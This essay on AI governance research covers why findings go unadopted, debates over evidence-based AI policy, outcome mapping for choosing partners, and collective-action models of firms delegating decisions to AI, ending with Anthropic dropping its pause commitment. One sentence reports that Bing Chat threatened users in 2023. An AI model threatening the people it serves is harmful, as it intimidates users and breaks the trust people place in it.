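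That estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. It also applies only to mayors who chose to come, and the average gain across everyone invited is about 4 points. These mayors were close to ideal addressees because they wanted more revenue, controlled local tax collection, and could send letters cheaply. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, would have worked just as well.

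City departments in the United States often did not act on evidence, even when it was their own. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 cities worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, on 73 randomised trials of reworded letters, emails and similar messages. A typical trial tested whether a simpler letter got more people to pay an overdue fine. City staff helped to design the trials and received the results. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) later asked every department whether it had used the new wording after the trial, and found that it had in 20 of the 73 cases (27%).

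This rate is close to the one in four in the example above, but it probably overstates how often the cities acted on the evidence. They adopted 30% of the messages that had clearly worked and 25% of those whose estimated effect was negative. An actor who follows research should adopt a much larger share of the first group than of the second. Adoption did rise with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but with so few trials this could be chance.

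Whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial mattered far more. The department kept the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where it had, but in only 6 of the 52 where the message was new. DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed experts, who expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55. Nobody assigned messages to the two groups at random, so the groups may differ in other ways, but the gap persisted when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city. They attribute it to inertia, because someone already prints and posts an existing letter and can easily change the words, whereas a new letter needs staff and a budget after the trial ends. City employees said that priority from their leaders would help them most to adopt successful messages, and they ranked stronger evidence near the bottom.

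At adoption rates like these, perfect research in the earlier example would be worth about 1.2 to an actor who only has to adjust a routine and about 0.2 to one who has to start something new. This is a good reason to approach the underwriter before the securities regulator. She already sends out an application form every year, while the regulator might have to create a disclosure rule and find people to enforce it. But unlike changing the wording of a letter, actions against competitive delegation will often cost money and threaten someone's business, so the 27% adoption rate may well be optimistic.

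### Findings without an addressee

A team that applied the test strictly would abandon some research that turns out to matter. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have struggled to complete the sentence for their essay on structural risk, yet the essay gave other people a category they could use in their own thinking.

Carol Weiss, who later urged evaluators to spell out their theories, described this kind of influence in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), which sets out seven ways of understanding the use of research. The addressee test fits the one where a decision-maker has a problem and a study helps to solve it. In another, which she called enlightenment, ideas from many studies slowly change what officials regard as a problem, and the officials often can't name any study that influenced them. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research and policy, thinks enlightenment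 is probably far more common than direct use. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, also criticise the picture of a lone decision-maker who looks up the research, weighs it and applies it.

They are probably right about how research usually spreads. But the argument is too easy to use as an excuse, because the author of any unread paper can say it is slowly changing minds. Weiss herself warned that wrong ideas spread the same way as right ones. A team that hopes for this kind of influence could still say which belief it wants to change, among whom, and where the change would show up, such as in the questions a parliamentary committee asks.

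In 2020, Allan Dafoe made a different case against judging research by its findings. He accepted that research on AI governance matters only if someone eventually makes a better decision because of it, but he guessed that about 80% of its value lies outside the written product. The work trains people, gives them authority and contacts, and attracts others to the field, so that governments can call on capable advisers in a crisis. His example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his novel helped the physicist Leo Szilard see some of the dangers early. But the negotiations depended on technical details, personalities and disputes that nobody could have planned for decades ahead. It helped to have people like Robert Oppenheimer available when officials drafted a plan.

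The 80% is Dafoe's personal estimate, with no data behind it, and he was then running a centre that trained such people. It also provides only limited justification for vague research. Dafoe thought most researchers should still concentrate on producing good work, since that is how they learn and earn trust, and he expected the written product to matter more as particular problems became clearer and more urgent. Legislators are now voting on AI bills, so this exception applies to much more of the field than it did in 2020.

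A finding can still be well worth having when no one has been identified who would act on it, if the chance to collect it will disappear. For example, someone should record now how often boards review their AI's decisions, because the figure may be impossible to reconstruct in ten years, and anyone who wants to show that oversight has declined will need it. A chance to make new rules can also come suddenly, leaving no time for a two-year study.

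With other research, the person who would act on the finding is another researcher, who is easy to overlook. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, separates work that clarifies the problem from work that identifies options for dealing with it. A team clarifying the problem may have no official to name, because there are no options yet for an official to choose between. But it should be able to say what study would come next if it found that delegation depends on cost rather than on rivals. If the next study would be the same either way, the team needs to think more before it spends money on the current one.

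### Waiting for evidence on AI

People in AI policy also argue about whether to act before there is a finding. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The same year the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that require major commitments.

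*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that a high bar for evidence can stop governments from ever getting it. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others give no warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth.

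Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco industry's defenders, one of whom told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence." This striking similarity doesn't show that the recent calls are wrong. Asking for evidence is usually sensible, which is why it worked so well as a delaying tactic. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that it did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article more carefully, but they don't refute its argument.

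The two sides have since moved closer, at least on what governments should do first. Casper and colleagues want rules whose first purpose is to uncover risks, and list 15 goals for such rules. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, write that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts is a reason to generate it faster. The two sides still disagree about how much to do before the evidence arrives.

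Rules that gather evidence, like studies, need someone who will act on the findings. Suppose the actor in the earlier example faces a harm of 10 with a probability of 0.3, and a disclosure law that costs 0.5 would reveal whether the harm is real. If someone reliably acts on what the law reveals, it is worth 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. If someone acts only one time in four, it is worth 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. Weiss noticed that officials sometimes commission research so they can say they are looking into a problem, and a disclosure law could serve the same purpose.

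*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) at least had an obvious reader in California's governor, who had vetoed SB 1047 and could sign or veto the next bill. To judge whether the report mattered, we would also have to know what he would have signed without it.

It is fair to ask anyone who wants more evidence before acting which result would be enough, and by when. A legislature could write the answer into law. For example, the law could require boards to review their AI's decisions every quarter from the following July if companies report more than 20 serious failures of AI oversight in a year. This would make it harder for officials to keep waiting once reports passed the threshold, but it would also give companies a new reason to misclassify their failures.

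## Choosing partners and describing what they should do differently

The sentence in the addressee test covers a single decision. Many structural risks call for an organisation to change how it works over several years, and a team hoping to help needs a way to tell whether the change has started. Outcome mapping is a method for planning and tracking this kind of influence. Earl, Carden and Smutylo set it out in *Outcome Mapping* (2001) for the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian funder of research in poorer countries. They adapted it from a system Barry Kibel had designed for American social services, and tested it with organisations in Senegal, India and Canada.

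### Why it tracks behaviour

In outcome mapping, a change in behaviour counts as an outcome only if it occurs among the people and organisations that a programme works with directly. Earl and colleagues give the example of a programme that installs water filters in villages. Evaluators would normally count the filters and measure contamination before and after. An evaluator using outcome mapping would also ask whether the people in charge of the water test it, change the filters and call in an expert when necessary, because the water will not stay clean unless they do.

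They do not judge a programme by its distant impact. Large and lasting improvements usually have many causes, so no single programme can take sole credit for them. A programme's influence should also shrink as it succeeds. At the start it controls the budget and chooses its partners, but if local organisations take over the work, they will be making most of the decisions by the time people's lives improve. A funder that demands proof of impact is therefore judging the programme at the stage when it has the least influence.

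CISU's *Outcome Mapping*, a guide from a Danish association of civil society groups, explains the idea with three spheres. A project controls its own activities and outputs, can influence what other actors do, and has an interest in how conditions change for the people it wants to help. A fire service controls how many smoke alarms it gives away and can influence whether tenants fit them, while deaths in house fires lie in its sphere of interest. The line between influence and interest serves much the same purpose as Taplin and Clark's accountability ceiling.

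This is a fair way to decide what to hold a team responsible for, but a team could see every change it hoped for in its partners and still be wrong about whether those changes help anyone. Someone has to check separately whether they do.

### Boundary partners and everyone else

A team using the full method starts with a vision of the world it would like to see in three to five years if the work went extremely well. It then writes a mission describing its own contribution and lists its boundary partners, the actors it deals with directly and can hope to influence. Earl and colleagues chose the name because the programme stands at the edge of the partner's world, and the partner still decides whether to change. They expect a programme to have no more than four or five types of partner. Five farmers' organisations count as one type if the programme wants the same change from all of them.

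A team can identify its boundary partners by asking which actors it deals with directly and wants to behave differently. A funder that nobody is trying to change is what Earl and colleagues call a strategic partner, even if it is essential to the work. Beneficiaries are the people whose lives the programme hopes to improve. Some are also boundary partners, such as farmers whom a programme trains in new methods. But a woman who needs her housing benefit to arrive on time is only a beneficiary, because she doesn't have to do anything differently.

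Other actors matter a great deal, but the organisation cannot influence them. Earl and colleagues imagine a rural development charity that cannot influence the finance minister but can influence farmers' organisations, which can lobby the ministry. The charity therefore lists the farmers' organisations as boundary partners and leaves the minister out.

The method does not work well for opponents. Earl and colleagues want a programme and its partners to agree on the changes they are aiming for, and an organisation that rejects the aim will not agree to any. A team with opponents needs another way to track them.

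### Mapping allies and opponents

The Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a British think tank, uses a chart for this. Enrique Mendizabal and Ben Ramalingam devised it in 2007. As Mendizabal's *The Alignment, Interest and Influence Matrix (AIIM)* explains, a team states its policy objective, lists the actors who could affect it and places each on two axes. Alignment is how far the actor agrees with the team's aims and approach. Interest is how much time, money and public attention the actor gives the issue, whether for or against, so an actor with high interest and low alignment is an active opponent.

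An actor's position on the chart needs evidence from what it has said or done. In a workshop, participants write the actor's name on the front of a sticky note and the evidence on the back. Mendizabal suggests that if they can't agree where a ministry belongs, they split it into departments or even individuals, since these may well disagree with one another. An actor that nobody knows much about goes outside the chart, as a reminder to find out more.

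The team then marks which actors have the most influence over the policy and which it deals with directly. Those with both marks are the natural place to start, but Mendizabal leaves other choices open. A team might focus all its effort on a powerful opponent, or work with a weak ally whom someone powerful listens to. In his example, the team decides that one influential opponent is too hard to tackle, and hopes only that it keeps its current position or loses interest.

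The chart is limited by the knowledge of the people who fill it in. Mendizabal writes in a later article, *Analysing key policy actors with the alignment, interest and influence matrix (AIIM)*, that the chart works best when these people have broad experience of the policy process, and that a team may have to stop and gather more information before completing it.

### Three possible partners

Suppose a research group finds that public agencies are losing the ability to run services without AI. Its clearest case is a benefits agency whose AI system was down for two days. During the outage, staff decided only a tenth of the usual number of claims, although five years earlier they had decided every claim by hand. The group's vision is that people still get essential services when an AI system fails or a government wants to stop using one. It considers three partners. Everything in the table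 is invented.

| | National audit office | Agency's procurement team | Minister responsible for benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power** | Can examine any agency and publish what it finds, but can't order changes | Writes the agency's next AI contract | Can order every benefits office to keep staff in practice, and pay for it |
| **Contact with the group** | Two auditors commented on a draft of the study | A contract manager supplied data | None, after two refused requests for a meeting |
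| **Alignment** | High, since failed services are its business | Medium, since it wants a reliable service but fears a higher price | Low, since she has promised savings from employing fewer caseworkers |
| **Interest** | Medium, since it audits AI but has not looked at this problem | High until the contract is signed in the autumn | High |

The group chooses both the audit office and the procurement team because each can do something the other can't. The audit office can expose the problem across the whole government, but others must fix it. The procurement team can require the supplier to support regular days of manual work, though only at one agency. Both would be adjusting something they already do, which the trials in American cities suggested is an advantage.

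The minister has the most power, but the group plans no work with her directly. It can reach her through the auditors, because a parliamentary committee may ask her about a critical report if the audit office publishes one. A group that ranked actors by power alone would have started with her and probably spent a year asking for meetings. This group keeps her on the chart and watches what she says about staffing.

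Both choices carry risks. Before relying on the procurement team, the group should check whether the team can afford a more expensive contract while other agencies buy the cheapest. An audit office has to protect its independence, so the group can offer it a method and some data but should not expect to decide which agencies the auditors visit.

### Writing the outcome challenge and progress markers

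For each boundary partner, the team writes an outcome challenge, which describes how that partner would behave if the programme were extremely successful. Earl and colleagues suggest a formula that starts with "intends to see" and continues in the present tense. For the audit office, it might read:

*The research group intends to see a national audit office that regularly tests whether agencies can deliver essential services without AI, publishes the results, and returns to the agencies that did badly.*

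The team breaks this into progress markers, which are changes that someone could observe. It sorts them into early responses it would expect to see, more active changes it would like to see, and deep changes it would love to see. Each marker states who is doing what, and how. Earl and colleagues recommend no more than 15 for each partner, and their worksheet has room for four of the first kind, eight of the second and three of the third. They put more weight on the set than on any single marker, because the markers together show how far the change has gone.

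The markers should start just beyond what the partner already does. National audit offices, for example, already examine AI in government. In early 2025, Australia's audit office reported on how the country's tax office governs its AI. That July, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the federal agencies it studied had listed about nine times as many uses of generative AI in 2024 as in 2023. In either country, "the office examines how agencies use AI" would be a useless marker because the office already does this. But auditors can examine how an agency governs its AI without asking whether its staff could manage without it, so the research group's markers start with that question.

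| Grade | What the audit office does |
|---|---|
| Expect to see | 1. A manager gives two auditors a week to check the group's findings against the office's own files |
| Expect to see | 2. Auditors who are already examining an agency's AI ask when its staff last handled cases without it |
| Like to see | 3. Auditors watch staff at one agency work through a sample of cases without AI, and record how many they finish and get right |
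| Like to see | 4. The office publishes the results, names the agency and sets a date for a second test |
| Love to see | 5. Auditors run the test at every essential service that relies on AI, without the group's help |
| Love to see | 6. The office retests the agencies that did badly and tells parliament which have improved |

It is easy to set markers too low or too high. *Unpacking the Theory Behind One Health Food Safety Programs* acknowledges that its project to make pork safer in Vietnam probably did both. One marker for slaughterhouse workers and pork sellers was that they agreed to take part, which may have been too simple. Another was a consistent change in how they worked, which may have been more than the project could achieve. For the audit office, assigning two auditors for a week is a better first marker than sending auditors to a meeting, because the office has to give up some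 of their time, whereas people go to meetings out of politeness.

Earl and colleagues keep numbers and deadlines out of most outcome challenges, and make dates optional for markers, because they worry that teams will pursue whatever is easiest to count. This conflicts with the advice to give every sign of failure a number and a date. Dating only the early markers seems a reasonable compromise. If the office has met neither of the first two markers after six months, the group should probably try someone else, but nobody can predict which year a habit of testing will take hold.

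### Planning the work and keeping records

The team next decides how it will help, using a grid that Earl and colleagues call a strategy map. The rows separate work aimed at the partner from work aimed at the partner's surroundings, and the columns distinguish direct action, persuasion and longer-term support.

| | Direct | Persuasive | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at the audit office** | Write a test that auditors can run in a day | Train auditors to use it | Pay a former auditor to advise the office through its first three tests |
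| **Aimed at its surroundings** | | Publish accounts of what happened when AI systems failed | Bring together audit offices from several countries to compare results |

One box is empty because the group can't change the rules that the audit office works under. Earl and colleagues accept such gaps, and point out that a programme controls only what it does directly. The group can make sure the test exists, but the auditors decide whether to use it.

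For monitoring, the team keeps up to three journals and meets every two or three months to fill them in. In the outcome journal, the team rates each progress marker low, medium or high, and records the evidence, any surprises and who else contributed. The strategy journal covers what the team did and how well it worked. The performance journal covers the team's own habits, such as whether it asks outsiders for criticism or makes time to try new ideas.

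In June, for example, the group might rate its third marker "medium" because auditors had watched the caseworkers but not checked their decisions. Under contributing factors, it might note that another agency's AI failed in April and newspapers covered it for a week. That failure may have done more to interest the auditors than the group's training did. People who use outcome mapping assume only that the programme contributed something, and they need other methods to find out how much.

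### Adapting the method to policy research

ODI's staff were already teaching researchers how to influence policy when they came across outcome mapping in 2005. They had looked for influence mainly in the wording of policy documents, and began to look for it in the behaviour of the people who shape policy and carry it out. Young, Shaxson and colleagues describe this change in *ROMA*, a guide to ODI's version of the method. They list nine kinds of change to look for, including changes in what officials say about an issue, whom they consult, what a policy contains, and whether the people who carry it out have the skills and incentives to do so. They advise choosing at most three for each actor.

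The research group might try to change how the procurement team words its next contract, whether the team consults caseworkers before signing it, and whether contract managers enforce it afterwards. Enforcement is easy to forget because a clause about manual work would look like a success as soon as the agency signed the contract.

Young and colleagues also recommend writing a "theory of no change", which explains why things are likely to stay as they are. In the example, the agency saves money every day that its caseworkers don't practise. Failures are rare, and each manager can hope that the next one will happen after she has left. The minister wants the savings, and nobody measures how much skill the caseworkers have lost. An audit office could fix only the missing measurement by itself, which is another reason to start there.

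They say a backlash can be a good sign because it shows that people are paying attention. That is sometimes true, but a team could use this reasoning to count any reaction as progress. The research group should decide in advance what kind of opposition would mean the plan was failing, such as the audit office dropping the test after the ministry complained.

### What users have found

Most of the evidence on outcome mapping comes from people who use it. Van Ongevalle and Peels (2014) gathered feedback from 43 users for the Outcome Mapping Learning Community, a network of practitioners. They concluded that the method helped programmes work with partners who had different expectations, learn about their own effects, account to several parties at once, and adapt when circumstances changed. These benefits are plausible, but people who had abandoned the method were probably less likely to take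 part. The study also can't show whether the same programmes would have done worse with an ordinary logframe.

The time required is easier to estimate. Earl and colleagues designed the planning workshop to last three days, with 18 to 25 participants, so a group of 20 would spend 60 working days on it. They expect each monitoring session to take one person about a day and everyone else a few hours. If "a few" means three, a team of six that meets every two months would spend roughly 18 working days a year on monitoring. INTRAC's *Outcome Mapping* (2024), a review by a British charity that trains civil society organisations, warns that the time may be out of proportion for a small project. In a very large programme, it can be hard to work out whose behaviour needs to change.

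The journals also produce a lot of text that is hard to analyse. The Vietnamese project found some of its early journal data messy and inconsistent. In the Outcome Mapping Learning Community's *20 years of Outcome Mapping* (2021), the method's supporters agree that the volume of data has limited how well programmes can adapt to what they see, but they expect software for sorting qualitative data to make it more manageable.

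Another worry is that most of the data come from the programme and its partners, who both have reasons to report success. Earl and colleagues reply that, in their organisation's experience, staff are often harder on themselves than an outside evaluator would be, and that outside evaluators can use the journals later. But the claim about staff is one funder's impression of its own programmes, and staff may be less frank when their next grant depends on what they report. The research group can partly avoid the problem by choosing markers that leave a public trace. Anyone can check whether the audit office has published a test, and the agency can confirm whether auditors came.

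For structural risks, the bias towards friendly actors is probably more serious. Teams choose partners they can influence, agree on the markers with them and then record their progress. INTRAC notes that the method may be of little use for detecting change in people outside a programme, such as the targets of policy work. But the most important actors often have a reason to resist, like the minister who promised savings. The group could report good progress with its auditors for years while the benefits agency lost its last experienced caseworkers.

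Practitioners have tried to correct for this. *Alignment, Interest, Influence Matrix (AIIM)* (Hearn, 2014) recommends ODI's chart for considering opponents and uninterested people as well as boundary partners. The Outcome Mapping Learning Community says that users now map all the main actors, with their motives and relationships, before choosing partners. Both steps help a team notice its opponents but give it no power over them. The research group should also track at least one figure that doesn't depend on its allies, such as how many claims the benefits agency can decide by hand each year.

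Few teams need the whole method. According to INTRAC, organisations often use the three grades of progress marker without the rest, or put an outcome map inside a logframe that a funder requires. Earl and colleagues accept "light" monitoring, in which a team meets to discuss its partners' progress but doesn't document it. A programme in Zimbabwe instead shared the record-keeping with its partners. *Supporting the boundary partners to participate in the monitoring process* (Chipimbi and Van Ongevalle, 2009) describes the half-day workshops where those partners learned to fill in their own journals.

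The research group could manage with much less than three days. By the manual's timings, an outcome challenge, a set of progress markers and a strategy map take two and a quarter hours per partner, so the group could plan for both the audit office and the procurement team in a day. It could keep just one outcome journal, for the audit office, and add the benefits agency's contract-signing date to the calendar.

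## Checking whether any actor can afford to act alone

A boundary partner can agree with every progress marker and still be unable to meet them because it would lose business to its rivals. Unlike an audit office, most companies have rivals. Suppose one company's directors bring back weekly check-ins with their AI because of the boardroom study. After a year of losing contracts to faster competitors, the directors cancel the check-ins, or the shareholders replace the directors. The theory of change then fails even though the researchers persuaded the right people.

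Before relying on a link like this, a planner should work out what the actor would lose by acting first, and how many others would have to act with it to make that loss worth accepting.

### Ten competing firms

Suppose ten identical firms each decide whether to delegate certain decisions to AI. In this invented example, delegating earns a firm 3 but does damage that costs every firm 1, including the one that delegated. The damage might be a loss of public trust in the industry, or a shrinking supply of people who can still do the work.

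A firm that starts delegating gains 3 and loses 1, so it is better off by 2 whatever the other nine do. All ten therefore delegate, and each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, whereas each would have 0 if none of them delegated.

| Firms holding back | Each firm that holds back gets | Each firm that delegates gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −7 |
| 1 | −9 | −6 |
| 3 | −7 | −4 |
| 4 | −6 | −3 |
| 7 | −3 | 0 |
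| 10 | 0 | – |

A firm that holds back alone gets −9, because it suffers the damage from nine others and earns nothing. Three firms that hold back together get −7 each, the same as if everyone had delegated. Four get −6 each. Four is therefore the minimum viable coalition, the smallest group whose members do better by jointly holding back than they would if everyone delegated. But any one of the four could go back to delegating and get −4 instead of −6. A penalty above 2 for doing so would make holding back the better choice.

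The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the general problem in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which studied either-or choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. One of his main quantities was the minimum size of a viable coalition. Members of such a coalition gain by joining, even though they resent the free riders, who do better.

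Schelling also noticed that a coalition can be too large for the remaining firms to gain by joining. Once four of the ten firms hold back, the other six get −3 each, and four of those could raise their payoff to −2 each by forming a second coalition. The last two firms would then get 1 each by delegating but only 0 by joining. If the first coalition had seven members, the other three would already get 0 each and would gain nothing by joining. When firms sign up in groups, the process can therefore stop before all of them have joined.

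The minimum of four firms assumes that the damage falls when a firm holds back. Schelling's counterexample is whaling, where no number of restrained whalers will benefit if enough other ships hunt without limit. Work that moves abroad has a similar effect. If firms outside the ten take over half of the delegation that members give up, the coalition needs seven members. If they take over 70%, all ten firms could hold back and be no better off than before.

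These ten firms would at least like someone to stop them all from delegating, but they would not if most of the damage fell on other people. If each delegation cost each firm only 0.2, universal delegation would leave every firm with 3 − 2 = 1, and no firm would gain by joining a coalition to refrain. The firms would be more likely to form a coalition to lobby against restrictions.

### Firms that would hold back if others did

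Some races are easier to stop. Schelling's paper opens with professional hockey players who went without helmets in 1969, even after one of them, Teddy Green, suffered a terrible head injury. One player told *Newsweek* that this was foolish but he did it because the others did. He added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Another, Don Awrey, said he would wear one whatever anyone thought, but Schelling reports that television viewers in Boston knew he did not.

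Some players went without helmets because they thought wearing one would make them play worse, which puts them in the same position as the ten firms. Others mainly feared ridicule, and would happily have worn a helmet in a team where most people did. This second group was in an assurance game, in which each person prefers to cooperate if he is confident that enough others will.

The ten firms would be in an assurance game if, for example, customers and job applicants came to expect restraint, so that a firm that held back gained 0.5 for each other firm that did the same. A firm would still do better to delegate if fewer than four others held back, but it would do better to hold back if five or more did. If six firms started holding back on the same day, none of them would have a reason to stop, and the other four would want to join them. This would require no penalty, but the six would need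 to trust each other on the first day.

A planner can't find out which game the firms are in just by asking them, because every company wants to seem willing to hold back. What firms did when a rival held back is better evidence. If they went after its customers, the planner should assume they will do so again.

A rule can also change how restraint looks to others. Schelling suggests that a hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might have seemed cowardly, while nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. A director who insists on reviewing the AI's decisions could well look timid to shareholders until a regulator requires everyone to do it.

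### Promises that depend on other firms

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back as long as certain others do. Suppose four of the ten firms make this promise to one another. If one breaks it and the other three respond at once, all four go back to −7, which is worse than the −6 they had, so none of them has a reason to break it.

In practice, the others need time to notice. If they take a year, the firm that cheats gains 2 in that year and loses 1 in each later year, so cheating benefits it only if it plans less than three years ahead. If they take three years, the firm gains 6 first, and cheating leaves it worse off only if it plans more than nine years ahead. Faster verification could therefore strengthen the agreement more than further promises would.

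An agreement among all ten is more stable if one defection ends it for everyone, because a defector still gains 2 in the first year but then loses 7 a year. Getting all ten to sign is the difficulty.

The wording of the promise also matters. If every firm promises to hold back once all the others have, they can all keep their promises without any of them ever starting. Firms can avoid this by agreeing to start together on a fixed date once enough of them have signed.

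### Matching the remedy to the cause

The same behaviour can call for quite different remedies, depending on what keeps the firms delegating.

| Why firms keep delegating | Remedy that fits | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubts that the others will hold back | A shared standard with a common start date, or conditional commitments | Too few firms sign to reassure the rest |
| Delegating pays whatever rivals do | A binding rule with a penalty larger than the gain | The work moves to firms the rule does not cover |
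| Other people bear most of the damage | Liability or a tax that makes the firm pay for it | Nobody can trace the damage to a particular firm |
| Rivals can't see who is delegating | Verification by an outside inspector | The firms choose which records to show |
| Customers reward the fastest or cheapest firm | Joint demands from large buyers | The buyers are competing on price themselves |

Several causes may apply at once, and a remedy for one can fail because of another. For example, a group of hospitals could refuse to buy from suppliers that let AI settle complaints without human review. In the ten-firm case, this boycott would have to take away more than 2 of the 3 that a firm earns by delegating. But a hospital that quietly kept buying from the cheapest supplier would save money while the others kept up the boycott, so the hospitals would need an agreement of their own.

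Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, each member gets only a small share of what the group achieves, so most members leave the effort to others unless someone compels them or rewards only those who contribute. A group does better if one member gains enough from the group's goal to pay for it alone. An owner of four of the ten firms would lose 4 from each delegation that earned it 3, so it would stop all four from delegating even without an agreement with the other firms. It therefore makes sense to look for one very large buyer, or one insurer that covers much of the industry, before trying to organise dozens of small ones.

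Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that groups sometimes solve these problems without an outside authority. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it could keep half the fines. Cows are easy to count, and the villagers expected to share the pasture with the same families for generations. Companies that use AI to compete usually can't see how their rivals make decisions, and new competitors keep arriving, so Törbel's approach may not work for them.

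### Whether anyone would enforce a rule

A plan that relies on a binding rule assumes that someone wants to enforce it. This assumption matters when actors gain from delegating whatever their rivals do, because a binding rule then looks like the obvious solution. In *Why Anticorruption Reform Fails*, Persson, Rothstein and Teorell (2013) argue that the same assumption ruined many campaigns against corruption. Reformers thought honest leaders needed better ways to monitor and punish dishonest officials, but where corruption was pervasive, there were few honest leaders to use them.

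*The Failure of Anti-Corruption Policies* (2010), an earlier working paper by the same researchers, describes this problem in African countries. Most people there condemned corruption and knew it harmed society. But very few kept fighting it, because the short-term disadvantages to them outweighed the benefits, and telling them more about the harm would not have changed that.

Governments can be in this position with AI. A ministry that expects to lose investment to a neighbouring country if it enforces a strict rule is a competitor too, and the planner has to repeat the ten-firm calculation with countries in place of firms. (Weak enforcement by a willing regulator is a separate problem.)

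Peiffer (2015), in *Corruption and collective action*, adds that corruption lasts partly because it solves problems for the people who engage in it. Delegating to AI often solves problems too. If a hospital lets AI sort its emergency patients because it can't recruit enough nurses, a fine won't fix the shortage, and the hospital may just pay it.

### Models of competition over AI

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins.

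Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is. If the leader's level of safety exceeds its advantage in capability divided by the enmity between the teams, the other team would rather cut its own safety and overtake. Enmity is 1 if a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster, and 0 if it doesn't mind who wins. With an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With enmity of 0.5, it can choose 0.4.

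Extra teams can make the race more dangerous. Information about capability can too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety to give up. Verification therefore probably helps if it lets rivals check each other's safeguards, but it may hurt if they also learn how close the race is.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They suggested that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, share more of the gains from cooperating and the losses from failing to, lose little when others cheat, and gain little by cheating. Meeting most of these conditions would change the payoffs in the ten-firm table. Their proposals included correcting false beliefs about rivals, working together on safety research, and opening development to more oversight. But the paper does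 not measure how far AI companies were from meeting the conditions.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) looks at the economics of firms that use AI, starting from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings, but the worker's reduced spending hurts every firm in the industry. In an industry of ten equal firms, each firm bears only a tenth of the sales lost through its own layoffs.

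In one of the paper's illustrations, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. Each automated task then saves the firm 0.7 of a wage. It also lowers workers' income by 0.7 of a wage, which reduces the industry's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of a wage. If the industry has very many firms, each ignores almost all of that loss, and they automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profits.

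Their formulas also cover partial coalitions. The results below assume ten firms and a plausible-looking but arbitrary value for how quickly tasks become harder to automate.

| Who decides together | Share of tasks each of them automates |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.7 − 0.035 = 66.5% |
| Four firms | 0.7 − 0.14 = 56% |
| All ten firms | 0.7 − 0.35 = 35% |

Four firms that cooperate move only a third of the way to the best level of automation, and the other six don't change theirs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that even four would keep cooperating, because firms can't observe each other's automation and can't easily reverse their own. They compare six policies and find that only a tax on each automated task fully solves the problem. With these numbers, the tax would be 31.5% of the wage. A tax on profits or a universal basic income would leave firms automating as much as before, because neither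 changes what a firm gains from automating one more task.

This is a theoretical result, and it depends heavily on what happens to workers who are laid off. If they found better-paid jobs, their spending would rise, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting income losses. They also discuss a 2025 model by Beraja and Zorzi in which firms automate too much because laid-off workers can't borrow while they look for new work. Even a monopoly would do so, so an agreement among competitors would not fix the problem.

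### Anthropic's pause commitment

In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

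Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem." It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* they saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

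In the ten-firm case, this is the firm that holds back alone and gets −9. Anthropic also claims that its pause could leave everyone else worse off. That is possible, but it's a forecast, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen."

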